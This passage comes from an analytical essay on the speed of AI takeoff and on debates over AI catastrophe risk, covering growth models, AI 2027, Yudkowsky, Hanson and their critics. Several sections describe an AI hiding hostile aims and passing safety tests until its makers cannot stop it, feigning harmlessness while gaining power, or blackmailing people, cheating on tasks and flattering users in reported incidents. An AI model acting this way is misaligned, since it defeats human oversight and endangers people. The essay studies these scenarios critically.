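The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes equally long. Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, which has a similar threshold. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, and keeps growing if each is 1.001 times as large. Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean five days rather than five years.

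The comparison supports his case less than it seems to. Generations of neutrons follow each other very quickly, while each generation of AI has so far taken months. If r were 1.001 and the first doubling took three months, growth would take about 360 years to reach the model's infinite limit. Crossing the threshold therefore produces an explosion only if r is well above 1 or the first doublings are very short.

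### What the model leaves out

A thousand researchers can't do in a day what one researcher does in a thousand days, because they duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. They also need computing power to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, account for these limits by including a number p in the formula, so that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. In the simple model, p is 1. Their middle assumptions imply that p is about 0.3. With r at 1.5, each doubling would then take 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.79, and the infinite series of doublings would take about fifteen times as long as the first. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so also depends on p.

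Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the initial boost shows how much these limits matter. They imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much research labour, but they expect software progress to be only about eight times faster, with a plausible range from two to 32.

The computing power needed for experiments may be the most serious obstacle. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms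 have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past. (Forethought, a research organisation, also published Davidson and Houlden's paper.) The same improvements could also shorten the training of new models, which can take three months or more.

AI also needs information about the world. A system can often find out quickly whether a program or a mathematical idea works, but in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate while progress in the broad ones doesn't. An AI company might then have extremely efficient software that was still not much use for running a factory or fighting a war.

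Cunningham and colleagues also show how a real acceleration could stall. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need almost no computing power, the total needed for training would only halve. They call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, even full automation may not be enough, because ideas can get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

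### How large is r?

Davidson and Houlden start from the best data they could find, an analysis of computer vision by the research institute Epoch AI. Each time research effort in that field doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. They then make five adjustments to this figure to apply it to a world in which AI does all AI research.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
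| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run also count | 4 |
| The supply of computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines on which to find new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They give r a range from 0.4 to 3.6. When they simulated many combinations of plausible values, AI made more than three years of progress in less than one year in about 60% of the simulations, and more than ten years of progress in about 20%. They assume that software can't improve forever, and that r falls towards zero as software nears its limit.

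Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Their final estimate of r, 1.2, is only 0.2 above the dividing line, while the smallest adjustment in the table is 0.5. Without the first adjustment, which rests on small experiments and studies of human productivity, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow down. But they also made three large downward adjustments, and if any of those is too large, r could be well above 1.2.

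Chan and colleagues report another set of estimates of r, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, growth becomes infinite within six years.

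Tom Davidson is an author of four of these papers, and Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and the earlier Forethought paper both draw heavily on the same Epoch AI estimates. The four papers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate investigations would be. Still, the central estimates are mostly above 1, so the evidence so far makes a sharp takeoff driven by software a serious possibility, though not close to certain.

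### The reasoning behind *AI 2027*

According to Davidson and Houlden, *AI 2027* bases its dates less on estimates of r and more on how long human researchers would need to build each more advanced system without AI's help. AI shortens that time, and shortens it further as it improves.

An important milestone in the scenario is the superhuman coder, an AI that matches the best human programmers but has poorer judgement about which research to pursue. In the scenario, it makes software progress about five times faster. About eight months later comes an AI researcher whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over a typical researcher at a leading company. Five months after that, AI is superintelligent in every kind of mental work. Davidson and Houlden estimate, very roughly, that the progress made in these 13 months would take ten years at recent rates. They give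 about a 20% chance that a software explosion would be even faster.

*AI 2027* assumes that a shortage of chips would not slow AIs doing research too much. To check this, its team asked human researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, and they expected to progress about 40% more slowly. If that is right, extra labour could still achieve a lot with the same chips. But these were guesses about a situation the researchers had not experienced, and the team had to extrapolate from them to a workforce hundreds of times larger.

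Narayanan and Kapoor expect new technology to spread slowly because institutions such as hospitals and courts adopt it cautiously. The AI Futures Project replies that the early stages of its scenario don't depend on these institutions, because AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and can give each new system to their own researchers immediately. The project also argues that progress can be continuous, as it is in its model, and still be dangerously fast.

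It also questions the idea that AI must learn slowly from experience. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, yet some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. AI currently needs far more data than people do, and if AI researchers could reduce that need, part of the delay would disappear. The teenagers' example shows that such learning is possible, but researchers might not soon discover how to reproduce it.

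The AI 2027 scenario may be fast partly because of how it was written. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a largely admiring review by one member of the institute, explains that the scenario's authors repeatedly imagined the most plausible next step. This method leaves out wars, trade disputes and other surprises. Some surprises would speed AI up, but the reviewer thinks others could delay it by much more. The single most likely story can therefore be considerably faster than the authors' median forecast. According to the reviewer, loss of control comes at the end of 2027 in the story and around 2030 or 2031 in the median forecast. The reviewer agrees with the scenario's emphasis on recursive self-improvement.

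### Before and after

A rapid takeoff would be less worrying if people could make AI safe beforehand. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in 2025 that people can't rely on this, in what is called the "before and after" argument. At some point, they say, AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone or take control permanently if it acts against people. Developers can repair a safety measure that fails before that point, but a failure afterwards could be fatal. So developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to do fatal harm, and then have to trust them on systems strong enough to do it.

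Small-scale tests usually work, but they may not show how an AI would behave once it could defeat its makers, because having that power might itself change its behavior. Suppose an AI has goals that conflict with its makers' goals, and can tell that they would shut it down if it misbehaved. It would have reason to behave well until they could no longer stop it. It would then pass a thousand safety tests, just as a reliably safe AI would, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and passing the tests should hardly change anyone's credence that the AI is safe.

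That is the worst case. A weaker AI might hide its aims badly, or researchers might learn to detect those aims by examining its internal workings, and then the tests would be informative. Engineers can also get some things right on the first attempt, as in Yudkowsky's example of the moon rocket, but only when they understand the parts very well. The argument therefore also depends on the claims that behaviour in weak systems is a poor guide to behaviour in strong ones, and that nobody understands AI well enough to manage without such a guide.

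The argument applies to a gradual takeoff too, since even then some system will be the first that could win. But developers would have tested a slightly weaker system and had time to learn from it. In a sharp takeoff, the last system they studied carefully might be many generations behind. Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise they need to notice problems. As a possible remedy, they mention that AI could also speed up safety research.

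### The demand for early tests

Gradualists often ask Yudkowsky for a prediction that can be tested in the next few years. He replies that two theories can agree about the near future and disagree about what comes later. In the feedback model, for example, suppose r is either 1 or 1.1, and the first doubling of software takes a year. Five doublings take 60 months if r is 1 and about 53 if it is 1.1. That difference would be hard to notice, because estimates of the overall yearly improvement in AI algorithms range from 3.5-fold to tenfold, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Yet if r is 1, each doubling continues to take a year forever, while if r is 1.1, the model reaches its infinite limit after about 16 years.

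Yudkowsky also has reasons to expect few warning signs in the economy. He thinks regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads until after more dangerous AI arrives. Powerful systems might also conceal what they can do. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to seem harmless for a year, during which economic growth would look disappointing.

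This reply is logically sound. But if both theories predict a few ordinary years, someone who expects a sharp takeoff can't count the absence of warning signs as evidence for it either. A forecaster who explains away every possible sign by citing regulation or concealment gives others no way to find out that the forecast is wrong.

The feedback version is easier to check than Yudkowsky's jump. Cunningham and colleagues think the most important measurement on this question is arguably the strength of the loop, tracked over time. They want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people and computing power. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. An r well below 1 would count heavily against a takeoff driven by software alone, and people could learn this before any catastrophe.

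## The objection that sharp-takeoff arguments are untested

Until someone measures the feedback loop well, the case for a sharp takeoff depends mostly on reasoning about events nobody has observed. Some critics object more to this reasoning than to its conclusion. They say supporters rely on concepts nobody has tried on other problems, hold a theory that fits whatever AI systems do, and tell detailed stories that sound more likely than they are.

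### Tested concepts and new ones

In a 2008 post from the foom debate, Hanson argued that forecasters should use abstractions that had already worked on similar problems. By an abstraction he meant the few features of a case that a prediction keeps while ignoring the rest. Predicting how hard a hammer hits, for example, requires knowing its length and the weight of its head, while deciding whether it would look good on a wall requires knowing its colour and texture. For a broad growth in ability, Hanson recommended the abstractions of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. He objected that Yudkowsky was using his own concepts about "optimization", which had no such record.

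Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* gives the fuller version. He takes Yudkowsky to be predicting that an AI built by a small project could go from low ability to taking over the world in perhaps a weekend. That would be a sudden and lasting rise in the growth rate of the world's overall capacity. The last three such rises came with humans, farming and industry, and Hanson draws a weak prior from them. Such rises are very rare, each of the three spread its gains more equally than the one before, and all three seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. Dozens of other factors have affected growth over the last few million years without any comparable effect. An AI that redesigns its own mind would be a new factor, but new factors seldom cause a sudden acceleration.

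Suppose there were sixty such factors and three accelerations. The starting estimate for a new factor would then be 5%. Hanson would allow a higher estimate if established ideas about growth gave a reason to expect more from this factor than from most.

Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that an abstraction has to come from somewhere. One person might predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock because other people did, while another might predict it from what the poison does to nerves and muscles, without having seen a case. Yudkowsky thought that calling humans, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" came close to assuming the conclusion. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass. But a thin ten-foot pin has little of either and is still awkward to carry, as people realise when they picture themselves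 packing it. Choosing the relevant features therefore takes causal reasoning, even for someone who then relies on past cases.

A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's "optimization process" was as broad as Hanson's "singularity". The hemlock example also favours Yudkowsky, because biochemists know a great deal about nerves. It would be less persuasive if they knew as little about nerves as people know about superhuman AI.

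Years later Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had "one true analogy", to the farming and industrial revolutions, and that nobody could talk him out of it. He preferred his conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which one of them would propose a specific step and they would try to work out what would happen. Hanson denied believing in one true analogy. He was asking forecasters to prefer categories that a research community had found useful, at least until AI had substantially improved itself and provided better ones.

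Yudkowsky is right that history doesn't determine how to count the causes of growth. The figure of sixty depends on how finely someone divides them, and self-improving AI could count as one factor among sixty or as the only one of its kind. But this doesn't make his own concepts more reliable. Nobody has applied them to many other cases, so nobody knows how often they lead to wrong conclusions.

Since then, economists and others have done much of what Hanson asked. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, study recursive self-improvement with the tools of growth economics. The tested concepts allow an explosion if the returns to research are high enough, and the evidence on whether they are is still limited. Two of Hanson's three lessons are about how innovations and their benefits spread. They count against a single project taking over the world, but are less relevant to whether the whole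 world could speed up.

### A theory that fits everything

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay in reply to critics who say its work will destroy the world. The essay criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is more about AIs' aims than about how fast AIs will improve. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that anything like present training methods will produce AIs with aims very different from human ones, and that once these AIs are stronger than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those aims.

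The book supports this with an analogy to evolution, arguing that someone who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction would have struggled to predict that people would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think the analogy fails because evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They compare gradient descent to upbringing, in which a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

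S.K., replying to the essay on an online forum, objects that upbringing doesn't control behaviour so reliably, and gives extramarital sex as an example.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the book offers almost no observations to support its theory. They agree that asking to see a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable, but they want predictions about weaker systems that could turn out to be false. The chapter on why AIs will have the wrong aims instead contains a dialogue between two aliens and a long story about a fictional company. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the book, similarly criticizes "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

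The book's online appendix lists six kinds of incident. In invented test scenarios, AI models have blackmailed people and chosen to let a person die. Another model regularly cheated on programming tasks. The chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and chatbots have drawn some users into delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would expect such incidents if AIs have "alien drives", but not if it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all human behaviors.

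The two sides are comparing the theory of alien drives with different rivals. The figures below are invented.

| Theory | Credence before the incidents | Probability it gave to such incidents | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is easy to make AIs nice | 40% | 10% | 12% |
| AIs have human-like drives | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| AIs have alien drives | 20% | 25% | 15% |

On these figures, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the incidents favour alien drives over easy niceness, by 2.5 to 1. Barnett and colleagues are also right, because credence in alien drives still falls.

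S.K. gives an example that is harder to call human. GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it, and two Claude models showed a similar interest. S.K. adds that Grok's outburst followed an employee's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, rather than a user's attempt to make it misbehave.

AIs with human-like drives may also be dangerous. A commenter on a reposted copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues calls the question of alien preferences a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster. The essay answers that such behaviour is rare in AIs, as it is in people, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs with similar morals. S.K. thinks the two cases differ because one brilliant person could not commit genocide and rebuild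 civilisation alone, while AIs might be far better than people at acting together.

### What good behaviour is worth as evidence

In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues wrote that millions of people used AI every day and rarely, if ever, caught it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its aims, because developers train it over and over until it sounds friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that anyone's friendly behavior could be dismissed in the same way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

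They are right about the colleague, but mainly because the prior probability of poisoning is so low. Suppose one colleague in a million is a poisoner, a poisoner is certain to bring food today, and an ordinary colleague has one chance in twenty of doing so. The cookies then make poisoning twenty times more likely, but the probability is still only about 1 in 50,000. People know murderous colleagues are rare because they have known many colleagues. Nobody has similar experience of superhuman AIs, so the example assumes the low prior that the two sides are arguing about.

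Bayes' rule makes the charge of unfalsifiability more precise. Suppose someone has a 20% credence that AI has dangerous aims it will act on once it is strong enough. Suppose also that if AI is safe, there is a 95% chance that today's models will behave well. If they do behave well, how much the person's credence should change depends on how likely that behavior would be if AI had dangerous aims.

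| Chance of good behaviour if the dangerous-aims theory is true | Credence after good behaviour | Credence after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 19.1% | 33% |
| 30% | 7.3% | 78% |

Only in the top row is the theory untestable on present systems. Nothing these systems do can count against it, but nothing they do can support it either, and its believers would have to give up the list of six incidents. In the middle row, a believer can consistently treat an incident as important and its absence as almost nothing. The absences add up, though. Ten independent observations of good behaviour would lower the credence from 20% to 13%. (A million friendly conversations with one model are not a million independent observations, because they all result from the same training.)

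So the two sides need to settle what the theory predicted beforehand. Barnett and colleagues think the theory most naturally predicts that people will catch AIs plotting, which belongs near the bottom row. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about AI for years without foreseeing language models or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way.

Defenders of the theory have reasons to prefer the upper rows. S.K. points out that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by rebelling. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, argues that training on human approval teaches an AI to tell people what they want to hear. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery. He believes tests do find a good deal of misbehaviour, but says he would not consider the models aligned even if everything seemed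 fine.

These are sensible reasons, but they are stronger if someone gave them before seeing how the models behaved. Otherwise it is too easy to move up the table. Suppose a believer's 20% is split evenly between two versions of the theory, one that gives good behaviour a 90% chance and one that gives it 30%. When the models behave well, the first version goes from half of the believer's credence in the theory to three quarters. Their total credence should still fall from 20% to 13.6%, even though they can now truthfully say that the version they mostly hold always predicted good behaviour. Someone who switches to that version and stays at 20% is ignoring evidence.

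The sceptics' own forecast is similarly untested, because today's models should behave well whether present methods will keep working on superhuman AI or will fail only later. Barnett and colleagues also cite the record of cars, aeroplanes and electricity, which people made safer by fixing what went wrong. They say that language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became far more controllable in the same way. This record is good evidence about failures that leave people able to try again.

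### Intermediate systems and the charge of theology

Barnett and colleagues doubt that AI will cross the sharp line that the "before and after" argument requires. They see a wide range of power between an AI anyone can switch off and one that can defeat everybody. Microsoft is in that range, since it would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. AIs in that range could resist control in some situations but not others, and people would have time to notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared slow progress to raising hostile dragons, which will roast their keepers once grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

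Harms says that the book's core argument doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff. A slower takeoff would give people more intermediate systems to study, but how much they learned would depend on whether a dangerous AI would reveal itself too early. It might, if it expected its makers to replace it and decided that a small chance of success was better than none. S.K. expects AIs to know when people are testing them, and thinks they may not try until they can succeed. In that case, people would mostly see more good behaviour from the intermediate systems, which, for the reasons already given, is weak evidence.

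The essay also calls Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science. Barnett and colleagues mean that the book builds elaborate theories about ideal, immensely powerful beings, supports them with long chains of abstract reasoning, uses parables where it should define its terms, and ends by offering salvation or doom. They distinguish this from simply being wrong, since belief in a flat Earth is wrong but starts from observations.

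S.K., a sympathetic reader, accepts part of this objection, calling Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an "unfortunate quirk" that makes his arguments look worse than they are. But a commenter on the repost of Barnett and colleagues says that if someone argues a future system would have certain dangers, pointing out that nobody has seen them yet doesn't answer the argument. The commenter adds that when researchers do produce dangerous behaviour in today's models, people dismiss the result as an artificial demonstration.

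The commenter is right that logical arguments count, but an argument can't make its conclusion more certain than its premises. The claim that training will give AIs aims nobody intended is about how a particular process works, so it needs evidence like any other such claim. The feedback argument for a sharp takeoff is not much like theology, because researchers can measure how much progress AI research produces and might find that it is too little for a sharp takeoff. The comparison is fairer for a claim about hidden aims if no observation before the catastrophe could count against it.

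Harms also thinks readers misunderstand the book if they expect it to justify its authors' confidence. He reads it as arguing that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, not that readers should be 90% sure of this. He says the authors' pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions without finding any, and that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as they are is probably making a mistake. This answers the charge of overconfidence, but it bases the authors' confidence on a search that readers cannot check.

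### Detail and probability

Every uncertain detail makes a story less probable, because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. Yet details often make a story more convincing, because they show how one thing could lead to another. People tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events because they start from the probability of a typical step and don't reduce it enough. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%.

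*AI 2027* gives its events dates, some down to the month, so the chance that everything in it happens as written is tiny. The same is true of any equally detailed story in which AI progresses slowly. This doesn't make a sharp takeoff unlikely, since one could happen in many other ways. The objection is stronger against readers who treat the story's vividness as evidence for its dates.

A story can also mislead about timing even when every step in it is reasonable. Suppose AI has to pass four milestones, and each has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking two years, independently of the others. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will tell a story that lasts two years, but there is only a 13% chance that all four steps go that quickly, and the median total time is five years. This is how a scenario can be much faster than its authors' median forecast, as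 MIRI's reviewer said of *AI 2027*.

### The reply about multiple stages

Breaking a forecast into steps can also produce an estimate that is far too low. If someone lists six steps and gives each an 80% chance, the product is about 26%. At 60% each, it is about 5%. Either figure can seem modest for a single step, but using 60% instead of 80% cuts the final estimate by more than four-fifths.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the danger with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. According to Arbital, a low figure might have been reasonable in August,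 but the mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only an even chance at the next.

A made-up case shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose a candidate faces six stages. There is a 10% chance that he is strong and passes each stage with probability 90%, and a 90% chance that he is weak and passes each with probability 40%. Before the race, his chance of passing any single stage is 45%. Multiplying the six chances as if the stages were independent gives him a 0.8% chance of passing them all, but the correct figure is 5.7%, about seven times as high. If he passes the first four stages, he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the fifth is 77%.

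Arbital lists other ways the method can go wrong. An outcome may not require every stage on the list. Silver's sixth stage, for example, was a contested convention, which Trump avoided. People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

That goes too far, because multiplying is correct when each probability is conditional on the stages before it. Jeff Kaufman had multiplied probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, would work. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* recounts that Yudkowsky presented him as the worst example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities had all been conditional, though he hadn't made this clear enough.

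The same dispute came up over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI. Harms sets out the five stages behind that estimate.

| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does, if nothing earlier has | Chance that a catastrophe is still coming |
|---|---|---|
| People never build AI that could take over | 10% | 90% |
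| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better safety methods make it safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| It alarms people early, and they shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| It turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger knew about the supposed fallacy and argued that he had avoided it. He had conditioned on each earlier failure, and he thought AI differed from the Trump case because failing at one stage would not make failure at the next almost certain. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply the probabilities.

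Harms replies that the blogger said "given the earlier stages" but didn't adjust his later figures far enough. If ordinary training had failed, that would suggest that AI was hard to make safe, so better methods would be less likely to succeed. For example, if the chance that better methods work fell from 70% to 40% and the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 40%, with his other figures unchanged, the total would rise from 2.6% to 7.8%.

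Harms also objects to rough, general-purpose estimates for each stage. He imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any one year and applies this to a hundred years in turn. Each figure sounds safe, but together they imply a 63% chance of catastrophe. And he lists dangers outside the five stages. People could use an obedient AI to kill, a single rogue system could do immense harm even if most others were safe, and humanity could gradually lose out to machines. (The blogger had given misuse a separate 8%.)

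A long list of dangers can bias an estimate upwards, just as a long list of hurdles can bias it downwards, so someone who distrusts one kind of list should distrust the other for the same reason. Ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance that at least one happens, and a worried forecaster can always add more routes.

Simulations such as Davidson and Houlden's avoid some of these problems, because the modeler doesn't have to commit to a single scenario or give each stage a separate probability. But the modeler still has to choose a range for each input and decide which inputs tend to be high or low together. If the model leaves out an important obstacle, running it more times won't reveal the mistake.

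## The objection to giving AI catastrophe a probability

Harms and Bentham's Bulldog disagree about how to estimate the chance of each stage, but both think the final figure is worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject such figures as a basis for law. They don't mind researchers or companies making these forecasts for their own use. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may build owes those people a justification, and that nobody can support any particular probability of extinction from AI well enough to provide one. They describe the objection as empirical, so better evidence could in principle answer it, though they don't expect that soon.

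### Three ways to support a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability of AI catastrophe by generalising from past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

A car insurer estimates risk from past cases. Its estimate might change by a fifth depending on which drivers it counts as similar, which is accurate enough for its business. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but could also count as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose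 control of it. They grant that AI forecasts differ from other forecasts only in degree.

Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. Nobody can calculate technological progress and government policy in this way. The growth models of Davidson and Houlden and of Cunningham and colleagues, which are newer than the essay, supply some theory about the speed of AI progress, but not about whether people would stay in control.

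That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as a scenario in which an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

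Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a good rule for legislators, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

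Policymakers can misuse the numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves optimists. To someone who takes the numbers literally, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, because billions of lives are at stake. A hundredfold error in the estimate would therefore matter a great deal.

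### What a track record can show

Superforecasters could reply that they have earned some trust. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that someone good at predicting elections wouldn't convince them that aliens will land within a year, because the skill may not carry over.

They add that ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated forecasts of rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the exaggeration affects only one event in a hundred and worsens the expected Brier score for that event by at most 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score. They conclude that nobody can detect this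 kind of exaggeration.

That conclusion holds for a record that mixes rare events with common ones, but a tester can examine the rare ones separately. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, that is good evidence of exaggeration, because if 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. Checking forecasts of one in ten thousand this way would take about 30,000 events. This solves the scoring problem but doesn't answer the aliens example, because a person could be an excellent judge of rare coups and earthquakes and still know nothing useful about AI.

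Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards high numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the true risk is one in a million and a 40% chance that it is 2.5%. She can expect the best score if she reports the average, about 1%, although she thinks the true risk is probably far lower. But anyone deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs that average, because the precaution is meant for the case in which the higher figure is right.

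### Rival worldviews

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor extended their objection from probabilities to scenarios. In their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe that essay and *AI 2027* as rival worldviews. Members of the *AI 2027* team often ask them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. When the team asks about 2035 or 2045, they offer no scenario, which the team regards as a weakness.

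Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this kind of forecasting is meaningful only within the other worldview. In their own worldview, the future depends heavily on what people and institutions decide. They think someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against looking for a middle position, because the two worldviews explain the effects of technology differently and a mixture may be inconsistent. That is a good reason not to blend the explanations, but people can still divide their credence between them. Someone might put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% if AI is a normal technology and 20% if the other worldview is right, and give the other worldview a 10% chance. Their overall estimate would be about 2.1%, without any inconsistency. Narayanan and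 Kapoor acknowledge in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, so they presumably give the other view some credence too.

The claim that background assumptions affect how people read the evidence has some support. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts researchers who think of intelligence as a single capacity with those who see many separate abilities, each suited to its setting. Both groups know that larger models do better on many tests. The first group takes this as progress towards general intelligence, and so worries mainly about superintelligence. The second sees only improvement on those tests, and so worries mainly about different dangers in different uses of AI. But the paper describes a continuum that includes mixed positions, so it doesn't suggest that researchers have to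 accept all of one group's views or all of the other's.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor claim to be stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, but then defend several propositions. These propositions help readers because they can be checked without first choosing a worldview, for example by looking at how quickly hospitals adopt AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor want more people to do such checking. They think much of today's forecasting effort will be wasted unless people get better at measuring the present, because nobody will be able to agree whether the predictions came true. The two camps already disagree about how fast people are adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a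 diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into a warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields.

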